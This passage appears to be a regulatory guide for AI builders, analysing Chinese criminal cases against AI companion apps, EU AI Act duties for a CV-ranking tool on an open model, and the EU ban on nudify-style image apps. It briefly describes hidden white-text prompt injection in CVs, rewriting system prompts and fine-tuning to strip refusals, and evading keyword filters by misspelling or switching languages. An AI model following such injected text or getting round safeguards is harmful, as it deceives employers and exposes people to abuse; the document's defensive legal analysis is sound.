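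The service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025 and had generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones by the time the police stopped it. Examiners classed more than 9,000 of 12,500 randomly selected stills as obscene, along with more than 5,000 of the animations. The six defendants received fines and prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

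The defendants had argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had "substantive control" over the output and had directly caused it. Judge Zhu Zhanglin added that technical neutrality was not a defense. She said a general-purpose model with its content limits in place isn't a criminal tool, but the defendants had deliberately turned this one into a tool for making pornography.

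"Substantive control" can't be the whole test, though. Every builder sets up the framework in which its users act, including the gym chain with the coaching app, and nobody thinks its operators should go to prison for each bad reply. Zheng's group differs because they kept working on the model until they got past its limits.

Zhu also said that courts should distinguish mass production from generation on demand, and public distribution from closed chats. Because AI can turn out pictures at one click, she would discount the raw numbers when setting sentences. That seems fair, but the two cases show how unpredictable sentencing still is. AlienChat took in about 21 times as much money as Zheng's service, yet its more heavily punished defendant got only two months more than the longest Yuyao sentence. (AlienChat's evidence was mostly text, which may explain some of this.)

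### Tighter rules since AlienChat

A builder starting a companion app in China today would find it much harder to claim that the rules were unclear. Standards introduced in November 2025 require filters against illegal and harmful content and require models to refuse questions clearly meant to elicit it, according to the South China Morning Post. Some developers had already expanded their lists of banned words and invited users to try to bypass their filters.

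In April 2026 five departments issued interim measures for AI services that behave like people, in force since 15 July. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that these rules target sustained emotional interaction and the risk that a human-like AI will manipulate its users. A companion app could therefore break them without producing any obscene text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pulled their companion apps because of the new rules. Removing the apps protects users from bad companions but also takes away ones that people valued.

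App stores are becoming another checkpoint for compliance. In November 2026, Apple added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps distributed in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Seeing this page can remind small builders that they have something to file, but a completed form doesn't show that a filter works.

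### Leaving safeguards out and taking them out

The two Ultraman defendants paid modest damages after failing to add safeguards. The people behind AlienChat and the Yuyao service, who removed limits that a model already had, went to prison.

AlienChat's makers did both, since they also failed to check the model's output. It is tempting to conclude that they would have stayed out of prison if they had simply left the system prompt alone. They probably would not have been convicted of producing obscene materials, because 刘 describes the prompt editing as one of the main reasons for that verdict. But no court has decided the point. Chinese criminal law also has a separate offence for network service providers who neglect their safety duties, which generally applies only after a regulator has ordered them to fix the problem and they have refused. A builder guilty only of an omission would thus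 normally get the warning that Zhou wanted for his client. (The EU, by contrast, now bans some image apps for lacking safeguards against sexual deepfakes.)

Relaxing a model's limits can be legitimate. A sexual health app needs a model that will talk frankly about sex, so its builder may have to write instructions that allow this. The builder can then add an output filter that allows medical answers and blocks pornography. AlienChat's makers loosened the limits without adding other safeguards. Old versions of the system prompt, with notes explaining each change, would help an honest builder show this difference, but they would be equally useful to a prosecutor if the builder's reasons were bad.

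The gym might accidentally weaken its model's refusals by fine-tuning it on old coaching chats. Both criminal courts relied on deliberate, repeated efforts to defeat the model's limits, so this accident looks closer to an omission. The gym's position would be worse if its own tests had revealed the damage and it launched the app anyway.

The hardest case for open-weight models is a builder that downloads a version whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Because the builder hasn't tampered with the model, it would have a decent defence if the crime is breaking a model's limits. Its defence would be poor if "substantive control" over the finished service is enough, especially if it chose the model because it never refuses requests.

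## The EU AI Act applied to a hiring tool built on an open model

The EU's AI Act, like the Chinese rules on generative AI, puts many of its duties on the organisation that offers a finished system to others. The number of duties depends mainly on what the system is for. A builder can make two products from the same downloaded model and have to prepare extensive documentation for regulators on one, but do little more than give users a notice for the other.

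Suppose a small software firm downloads an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It fine-tunes the model on old CVs and recruiters' decisions about them, adds a web interface, and sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm's own duties are fairly clear, but it is unclear what it can demand from the model's developer.

### Why the firm is the provider of a high-risk system

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. The weights the firm downloaded are a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do many different tasks and builders can put into many systems. The ranking tool, with its interface, instructions and scores, is a system.

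Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service "under its own name or trademark", whether or not they charge for it. The firm is therefore the provider of the tool, even though another company did nearly all the training. Employers that use the tool are deployers and have fewer duties. A company that built the same tool only for its own hiring would be both provider and deployer.

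The tool is high-risk because recruitment is among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Article 6(2) classifies systems with a listed use as high-risk, according to IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page from Malta's data protection authority. The Act makes an exception for some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not for systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by how well they would do a job is profiling.

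*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar product. A company rents a general-purpose chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. Under Article 25(1)(c), the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chat system's purpose, even if it makes no technical changes. The invented firm is a provider even without this rule, because it built the system itself from a bare model. Building it that way also leaves the firm with fewer rights to information.

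Schnurr also describes a harder case, in which a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in HR use it to summarise and compare CVs. If that were enough to make the company a provider, many ordinary users would be providers too. The concern is reasonable, although some of the companies that gave the series support or input, which include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, would probably benefit from a narrow reading. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification for consultation on 19 May 2026. This uncertainty doesn't help the firm much, because its tool only ranks applicants.

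### What the firm must do

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives a software firm that puts a model into an HR screening system as an example of a high-risk provider. The main duties would apply to the ranking tool roughly as follows:

| Duty | What the firm would do | Effect of using an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify how the tool could treat applicants wrongly, reduce those risks and keep checking | The firm has to look up or test for the model's weaknesses itself |
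| Data (Article 10) | Check that its training and test data are suitable, and look for bias | It can check its own CVs but not the developer's training data |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Describe the tool's design, testing and performance | The developer's model card may leave gaps |
| Logs (Article 12) | Make the tool record its operation automatically | Straightforward, because the firm or its host runs the model |
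| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let recruiters understand, question and overrule a ranking | Little effect |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Measure errors and protect against attacks | Published tests may not cover the fine-tuned version |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect evidence of how the tool performs and fix problems | The developer may not know that the firm exists, so it can't warn it |

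The firm also needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment (a check before sale that the tool meets the requirements) and an entry in an EU database. It can do the assessment itself, because the Act currently involves outside assessors for only one kind of Annex III system, biometric systems. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the Act also requires the firm to make the tool accessible to people with disabilities and to prove its conformity when an authority asks with good reason.

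An applicant can compromise the security of a tool that reads CVs by adding white text on a white background that instructs the model to rank them first. This is a very simple form of agent hijacking. The firm can remove hidden text before the model reads the CV, and it should test whether visible instructions also work. A published hijacking test might help it choose a model, but a test set in a simulated office, like CAISI's, is only a rough guide to how the model would behave in a hiring tool.

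Bias takes more work to detect. If past recruiters preferred men, fine-tuning on their decisions can teach the tool to do the same, even if the original model was fair. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. The firm would need about 860 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need to know each applicant's sex, which many CVs reveal. CVs seldom reveal ethnic origin or disability, and EU data protection law restricts the use of information about either.

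The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, adding an Article 4a that lets a provider process sensitive data to find and correct bias. The provider may do this only in exceptional cases, when other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. It must restrict access to the data, can't pass the data on, and must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The firm could start with invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and ask for real data if those tests leave serious doubts.

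The amendment also lets small companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation and keep their quality management proportionate to their size. The tool still has to meet the same requirements, so even a three-person firm has to run the bias tests.

Employers also have duties, which Teichmann lists as assigning people to oversee the system, following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system's performance and keeping its logs for at least six months. An employer whose recruiters accept every ranking without reading the CVs would have trouble showing real oversight. The firm that built the tool could discourage this by showing the evidence behind each ranking instead of a bare score.

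### From 2 December 2027, with an exception for older tools

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. (AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.) The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, so the firm may have only three months to use them before its duties begin.

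Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system first sold before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The firm could therefore launch the tool in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. If the tool is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers have to comply by 2 August 2030.

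This exception gives builders a reason not to improve their products, and an open-weight model makes that easy because no developer can replace the firm's copy. If the firm moves to a safer base model in 2028, a regulator could well treat the move as a significant design change, which would trigger the full set of duties. Keeping a model with a documented gap could be cheaper, but it would be risky if an applicant later sued, because the exception covers only the AI Act and would not excuse discrimination.

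### What the developer must publish

To assess the tool, the firm needs to know what the base model was trained on, how well it performs and where it fails. Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give builders this kind of information. The European Commission says it includes the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, integration instructions, the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected that data. Developers have had this duty since 2 August 2025. Those whose models were already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

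Most developers of open models don't have to provide this documentation. To be exempt, a developer has to release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 7-billion-parameter model is normally trained with far fewer.

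Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence doesn't meet the conditions for free and open-source if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 4 licence has such a threshold, so Meta should owe builders the documentation. The MIT and Apache licences have no such restriction.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish usage information that meets the Commission's minimum, which includes the model's capabilities and limitations. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, but the firm is unlikely to learn from either document whether the model rates Polish names lower than German ones. A warning that the model "may reflect social biases" might satisfy the minimum for usage information, although the guidelines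 call for enough clarity and detail to make the model usable.

A builder that gets too little information from a model's developer can complain to the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

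### An agreement with someone the firm has never met

Article 25(4) seems to give the firm a stronger claim. The provider of a high-risk system and the third party that supplies an AI model for it must specify "by written agreement" the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The rule exempts tools and components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, except general-purpose AI models, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The firm can therefore use an open-source PDF reader without an agreement with its developer, but it apparently needs one with the developer of the open model.

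Article 53 excuses the developer from writing documentation for builders, but Article 25(4) requires it to agree with any builder of a high-risk system on what information to provide. The two rules can be reconciled if Article 53 covers standard documentation for every builder and Article 25(4) covers the extra help that a high-risk product needs. The drafters kept general-purpose models out of the exemption in Article 25(4), so it is hard to argue that they forgot about open ones.

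It is much less clear how the agreement would come about, because the firm simply downloaded the model and the developer may never have heard of the firm. The Act's definition of making a model available includes supplying it free of charge, and the Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. This weakens any argument the developer could make that it doesn't "supply" anything to the firm.

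The licence is the only document the model's developer and the firm share. The firm accepts its terms by using the model, so it might count as a written agreement. But the MIT and Apache licences don't require the developer to provide information or help. A developer could add a page of terms for high-risk uses, with its test results and a contact address, and let builders accept the terms online. Article 25(4) lets the AI Office publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers, so developers might not have to write their own.

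A developer could also sell compliance support to builders without losing the Article 53 exemption, because the Commission doesn't consider optional paid services a form of monetisation as long as the model itself stays free to use. This would work best for companies that already sell support, and hardly at all for a university group that no longer works on the model it released.

The firm could also run the model through a hosting company and sign an agreement with it. The host can promise logs, security and notice of changes, but it can't explain training data it has never seen, so the agreement would cover only part of what the firm needs.

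If none of this works, the firm could be in breach through no real fault of its own. The 2026 amendment made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and the duty to make an agreement falls on both sides. A sensible regulator would probably be lenient with a firm that had asked for an agreement, kept the unanswered emails and tested the model thoroughly. But the firm shouldn't rely on that, because a regulator could equally tell it to choose a model whose developer will sign. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, and Schnurr reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was working on rules for the value chain. Like the high-risk duties, Article 25 applies to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, so there is still time to settle the question.

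### "Known limitations and failure modes"

Article 25(2) is more specific about what one company has to tell another. It applies when someone takes over the role of provider from the company that first put a system on the market. Under Article 25(1), they can do this by putting a new name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

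The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, this expressly includes handing over adequate technical documentation, giving targeted access for testing, and disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". This is very close to a legal duty to pass on documented gaps.

The firm doesn't benefit from this duty because the duty binds the first provider of a system, and the firm downloaded a model. If the firm had turned a complete open-source chat application into a hiring tool, it could have asked the application's provider for this information. Even then, the provider could have avoided the duty by clearly specifying, perhaps in a single line of a README file, that no one should change its application into a high-risk system.

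But the firm may owe the same information to its own customers. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking outside applicants and then uses it to decide on promotions. The retailer gives the tool performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the new provider. If the retailer had bought the invented firm's tool, the firm would have to tell the retailer about known failures, including any the firm had found in the base model. Forbidding high-risk uses wouldn't remove this duty, because the tool was high-risk from the start.

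Smaller changes are harder to classify. In Schnurr's variants, the employer uses the tool for more kinds of jobs, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist. Whether such a change makes the employer a provider depends largely on what the original conformity assessment covered. The firm could assess the tool for every type of job at the start, which would cost more but make its customers less likely to become providers by accident. Or it could assess the tool only for entry-level retail jobs and make each customer responsible for any use beyond those. Employers should check what the assessment covers before they buy the tool.

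### The one-third test

A firm that fine-tunes the model may also become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Article 53 would then apply to it as a model developer, on top of its duties for the tool.

In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the guidelines ask whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. For ordinary large language models, they give this approximation:

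C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the firm's model has 7 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²³. Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶), or 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

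| | Tokens | Operations | Time on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | 40 years |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²³ | 13 years |
| Threshold if the original computing is unknown | about 800 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 2 years |
| The firm's fine-tuning | 50 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 71 minutes |

The times are based on the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples. At 1,000 tokens per CV, the firm has trained on 50,000 CVs and would need five billion to reach the threshold. Repeated passes over the same CVs count as extra training, but a hundred passes would use only a thousandth of the threshold.

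If a builder doesn't know how much computing the developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with it. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations. The firm would still be almost 16,000 times below the lower threshold. If it did exceed the threshold that applied, it would have to document only the modification and the new training data.

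The test is easy to apply but a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most enhancements to finished models improved benchmark results more than using five times as much computing for training would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Judging by OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-safeguard, a short training run can also weaken a model's refusals. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly meant for the future.

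The weakness of the test matters little for the hiring tool. Seventy-one minutes of training on biased decisions could ruin the tool, but as the provider of a high-risk system, the firm must find and correct that bias however little computing it used.

### Models whose developers exclude the EU

A builder can also become the provider of a general-purpose model without fine-tuning it. Suppose a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, including inside other companies' products. If a builder puts the model into a system and sells that system in the EU anyway, the Commission considers the builder the model's provider.

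The builder would then owe a copyright policy and a summary of training content for a model it didn't train, and it may be unable to find out what that content was. It probably couldn't use the open-source exemption either, because a licence that bans use in the EU isn't free and open-source. It may also have broken the licence by ignoring the ban. A builder that wants customers in the EU should choose a model whose licence allows use there.

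Meta's restriction on the multimodal Llama 4 models does not seem to exclude Europe fully, since Europeans may still use products that others build on the models. If an American firm sold a hiring tool based on Llama 4 in Europe, Meta would therefore probably remain the provider of the model. A firm based in Germany would have no licence to build the tool.

### The same model in a shop

If the retailer with the support chatbot used this 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about parcels and returns, it would have far fewer duties. It would still be a provider, because it offers the system under its own name. But customer service isn't in Annex III, so the Act wouldn't require a risk management system, bias tests, logs or a conformity assessment.

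The retailer would mainly have to comply with Article 50, the transparency rule. According to Taylor Wessing's *EU AI Act*, when a system is meant to interact directly with people, they must be able to tell that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video also have to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Those whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. The retailer also has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, which used to require a "sufficient level" of knowledge.

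The Act therefore doesn't require most of the safeguards that a good support chatbot needs. A retailer could leave out the guard model, the refund cap and the test conversations without breaking any of the rules for high-risk systems. It could still face contract, negligence and product liability claims, and the Act's bans would still apply. Those bans now cover image apps without safeguards against sexual deepfakes.

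The lighter rules apply only while the chatbot's purpose stays the same. If the retailer's HR department started using it to rank applicants for Christmas jobs, it would become a high-risk system, even if its code had not changed.

### Should the law regulate builders directly?

Williams and colleagues are cautious about new rules for those who modify models, a large group that ranges from individuals to multinationals. During 2023, Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000. One set of rules would suit few modifiers, and compliance costs would burden the smallest most. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, though they note that harm is hard to trace to a modification.

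They would start with voluntary guidance for developers and builders, and require developers to guard against dangerous modifications. Governments would regulate builders directly only where builders could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Those rules might require a builder to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities or to report incidents.

Making developers responsible works reasonably well for closed models, because the developer can refuse certain kinds of fine-tuning, but badly for open-weight models, whose developers have given up that control. Williams and colleagues also observe that a builder with the weights may be better able to find and fix the risks it has added than one that fine-tunes through an API. Both points favour placing duties directly on builders that use open models, at least where the possible harm is serious.

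Teichmann is more comfortable with duties for builders, and would divide responsibility according to who controls the relevant part of the AI, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who can prevent it. These four principles work well for simple questions. For example, the firm chose to rank applicants, knows that hiring tools can discriminate, and earns money from the tool, so it should test for discrimination.

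The answer is less certain if the bias comes from the base model. The firm can foresee the problem and benefits from the product, but it may lack the skill and money to retrain the model. The developer has the skill, but it gave up control when it released the weights and may earn nothing from the firm's sales. Teichmann suggests that a small company should document the model's limits and test its own narrower use, while the original developer does the heavier work of improving the model. That division is fair, but it doesn't cover the case where the developer does nothing. Under the Act, the firm would then have to correct the bias in some other way, switch models or stop selling the tool.

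The AI Act has largely settled the argument for hiring tools by regulating builders according to what their product does, whether or not they modified a model. This also reduces the number of builders to regulate, since most don't make products for the uses in Annex III. The approach is weaker against the dangers that most concern Williams and colleagues, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company could take an afternoon to fine-tune an open model so that it no longer refuses requests, offer the result as a general chatbot, and remain outside Annex III and far below the one-third threshold.

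Some of Teichmann's proposals would help with the firm's most immediate problem, a lack of information. A standard format for model cards would show builders where to look for known failures, and a public portal could collect the cards and risk analyses in one place. Both suit open models because they don't depend on a contract with the developer. Teichmann would also have developers notify builders of newly discovered risks, which is harder when anyone can download a model anonymously. The portal could at least let builders subscribe to warnings about the models they use.

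## The EU ban on image apps without safeguards against sexual deepfakes

The AI Act lets most builders of ordinary apps decide which filters they need. Since 2 December 2026, however, builders can't offer an image app in the EU without adequate safeguards if people can easily use it to make sexual pictures of a real person without that person's consent.

The most obvious targets of the ban are "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. An image model invents a naked body that fits the person's face, pose and lighting, so the result can look real. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that a user needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and that the first few pictures are free.

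In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of only eight members, all women, were live on a site. But 22 members appeared on pages that effectively invited visitors to make such images, by linking to a nudify tool next to the member's biography, portrait or social media accounts.

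Much of the technology is free to download. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, alleging that such sites relied on open-source image models that people had adapted to make pornography. Many models don't even need adapting. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, covers tests by the watchdog AI Forensics, in which seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation. (That figure must come from a larger group, since one tool in nine would already be 11%.)

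The events that did most to speed up the law involved a closed model. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and girls in photos, and Grok often did. Because xAI ran the model itself, it could restrict the feature for everyone, and it did so after an international outcry.

The EU was already working on a package to simplify the AI Act when Parliament pushed to add a ban on image apps without safeguards against sexual deepfakes. In the final vote, Parliament approved the whole package by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release. Companies had until 2 December to make their systems comply. Older image apps get no exception like the one for hiring tools.

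### What counts as a prohibited image

The European Union's amendment added two points to Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, videos or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material.

Most of the wording in point (ba) limits what it bans. It doesn't cover a nude of an invented person, because nobody is identifiable. "Realistic" describes the person, not the setting, so a believable body on Mars counts, but a cartoonish or physically impossible one doesn't. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban usually doesn't cover a fake picture of someone in swimwear, even if it humiliates them. Many of the Grok pictures put women in bikinis, so the ban would not have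 covered all of them.

The person must explicitly consent to that particular image. Posting a holiday photo or having previously agreed to a different picture does not count as consent. Article 5(1b) does not cover edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown, such as brightening an existing nude.

Point (bb) applies regardless of consent and, according to Alexandersson's *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026), even if the children are fictional. The exception is for conduct that national law permits under a "without right" defence. This can cover some criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, an international association of abuse-reporting hotlines. Because the defence depends on the country, a builder should get legal advice before testing whether its app produces such material.

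### When the app itself is illegal

Article 5(1a) bans providers from offering a system whose intended purpose is to make prohibited images. This includes a website marketed as able to undress anyone in a photo.

A general image tool can also be illegal, but only if prohibited images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how it works, users can get them without significant technical modification, and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

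A published test such as AI Forensics' makes the outcome easy to foresee, as it would in a negligence claim. After the Grok affair, a regulator could probably argue that the outcome was foreseeable for almost any unfiltered tool that edits photos of people.

"Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again. An outcome that follows from most plain requests would clearly qualify, but the amendment sets no minimum success rate, so it's unclear whether one that appears once in 500 attempts would too.

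Retraining the model on pornography is a technical modification, unlike typing a request, and a builder shouldn't be responsible for a stranger who copies the same open model and retrains it. Loading a ready-made add-on is harder to classify, because training one may take a skilled person weeks while installing it may take a user only two clicks. If the app has a button for loading add-ons, the builder has made the modification trivial and should expect some users to load sexual ones.

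The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the images and correct misuse that the builder observes or others report. A builder can therefore break the ban without wanting anyone to make sexual images or removing any of the model's limits. This is much stricter than the Chinese criminal courts' approach to AlienChat, whose makers had deliberately rewritten the system prompt.

The rule for deployers is narrower and applies only if they use a system for the purpose of making prohibited images. An estate agent who uses an unfiltered image app to brighten photos of kitchens does not violate the ban, even if the app's provider does.

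The ban probably does not cover private individuals who make such images, although Alexandersson writes that it does. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may still break national criminal law or have to compensate the classmate.

### The safeguards in recital 12

Recital 12 explains what lawmakers had in mind. Recitals guide the interpretation of a regulation but are not binding rules, and this one only gives examples of measures that a provider could use. With a downloaded image model, most of them are up to the builder:

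| Safeguard in recital 12 | Who can apply it to an open image model |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Developer, before training |
| Refusal training | Developer, or builder through fine-tuning |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Builder |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | Builder, or a host that offers them |
| Content classification and filtering | Builder, or a host that offers them |
| Usage restrictions | Builder, through the app's features and terms |
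| Abuse detection | Builder, perhaps host |
| Notice and action (receiving reports and acting on them) | Builder, perhaps host |

The measures must be reasonable for the specific system. To be adequate, they must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited images, taking into account known misuse and any foreseeable way to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification.

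The word "demonstrably" makes testing hard to avoid, because a builder that installs a respected filter but never measures how well it works has little to show a regulator. The recital's phrase "sufficiently reduce" means the safeguards don't have to be perfect, although "reliably prevent" in Article 5(1a) sounds stricter. Only the article is binding, so a builder shouldn't rely too heavily on the recital's softer wording.

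### One photo editor, three versions

Suppose a three-person company in Portugal runs a photo-editing web app. Users upload a picture and type the change they want, such as a pink sky or a tidier background. Nobody at the company wants the app to make nudes, but the open image model it runs on undresses women on request, according to a published test.

If the company launches the app with no filter, it almost certainly breaks the ban. The test made the outcome foreseeable, users can reproduce it by typing a sentence, and the app does nothing to prevent it. Terms of service that forbid sexual images are a usage restriction, but without enforcement they stop only users who read and obey them.

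A keyword list blocks the crudest requests, and the company can write one in an afternoon. But users can misspell a word, switch languages or describe what they want indirectly. These workarounds are foreseeable and require no technical skill. The list also doesn't check the generated image, so if the model removes someone's clothes after an innocent request for a "summer look", the app delivers the result. It would also block harmless requests, such as one for nude-coloured lipstick. Better tools are widely available, so a keyword list alone would be hard to describe as state of the art.

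In the third version, an input classifier checks the request and the uploaded photo, an output classifier checks the finished picture, and anyone can report an image. The output classifier matters most because it can catch a nude however the user asked for it. The company could block every picture that shows intimate parts. This is stricter than the law, which allows nudes of consenting adults, but the company would never have to work out who consented. It would also block some harmless pictures from artists and new parents.

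Llama Guard 4 missed most harmful content in Meta's single-image tests. A builder whose filter missed most fake nudes would struggle to call it adequate. A classifier trained specifically to detect nudity should do better.

Even a good classifier won't reliably stop persistent users on its own. If it catches 98% of fake nudes and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. If the app suspends an account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 6%. But suspensions work poorly if the app asks only for an email address, because the person can easily open another account. The company also has to avoid suspending people whose beach photos the classifier blocks by mistake, so it could count a blocked attempt only when the request also looked sexual.

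The person in a fake nude is often not a user of the app, so the report form should work without an account. After a report, an employee can find the edit in the log, repeat it on a test copy, and adjust the classifier until it blocks that edit and similar ones. The company runs the app on its own servers, so every user gets the correction at once.

This version probably complies if tests of the whole app show that prohibited images rarely get through. The company has to be careful about how it runs those tests, because Recital 13 mentions red-teaming only in connection with child sexual abuse material, and there is no similar passage for fake nudes of adults. To be safe, the testers should use photos of adults who have explicitly agreed to the tests, or faces that don't belong to any real person.

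A cheaper option for the company is to let users edit backgrounds but not people, and have the app copy each person's original pixels into the finished picture. Many users would miss being able to fix someone's hair, but offering fewer features may be the most sensible safeguard for a company that can't afford good classifiers and regular testing.

### Weights, add-ons and apps that run at home

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain AI systems, and weights on their own are a model, not a system. On a literal reading, a developer could therefore publish an image model with no safeguards and leave compliance with the ban to whoever builds an app with it. Alexandersson notes that the Act's usual exemption for open source doesn't apply to prohibited systems, but considers it far from obvious that the ban covers distributing weights alone. In October, Shultz and colleagues were still recommending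 that the ban cover the misuse of open-weight models.

The argument for including weights is that they provide nearly all of the image-generating capability. The missing interface is a small obstacle, because a user with some technical skill can run the weights within minutes using a free, general-purpose program. However, a regulator that ignored the Act's distinction between models and systems would have trouble defending its decision in court. Weights bundled with a ready-to-use interface look much more like a system. Recital 12 mentions open releases, so the drafters clearly expected the ban to reach some of them.

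That passage covers how providers must correct a system after someone gets around its safeguards. Corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and the passage gives "open-source releases" as an example. A developer that can't recall thousands of copies might only have to publish a corrected version and warn users. The Portuguese company couldn't ask for the same leniency, because it fully controls its web app.

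Alexandersson counts developers as providers if they fine-tune an open model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux to undress people, or make a LoRA for this purpose. This reading would serve the aim of the ban, since the developer's intention is plain. But a LoRA, like those on the Hangzhou platform, doesn't work without its base model, so its developer could argue that it is even less of a system than the weights are.

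When an app runs on the user's own computer, the user holds both the model weights and the filter. If the user can turn the filter off by deleting one line of code, the deletion hardly seems a "significant technical modification", and the builder should expect people to share the trick. The builder could make the filter harder to remove, though probably never impossible, or move the editing to its own servers. Using servers gives the builder much better control, but users must then send it their private photos.

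However these questions are settled, the ban covers the Portuguese company, because it offers a finished system.

### Lawful nudes and the proof of consent

Recital 12 lists several uses that remain lawful. A clothes shop can let customers try on swimwear virtually as long as the pictures don't expose intimate parts. A clinic can simulate the result of breast surgery for a patient who agrees, and in exceptional cases doctors can use such images to treat someone who can't consent, for instance in an emergency.

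An app for adult performers who want AI-generated nudes of themselves can also be lawful, but it must collect consent reliably and be able to prove it later. A ticked box saying "this is me" proves very little. The builder could compare the uploaded photo with a live video of the user, which makes impersonation harder. But the builder would then have to handle face data alongside nude pictures, and a leak would seriously harm its customers. For a general photo editor, blocking nudity is far simpler than verifying consent.

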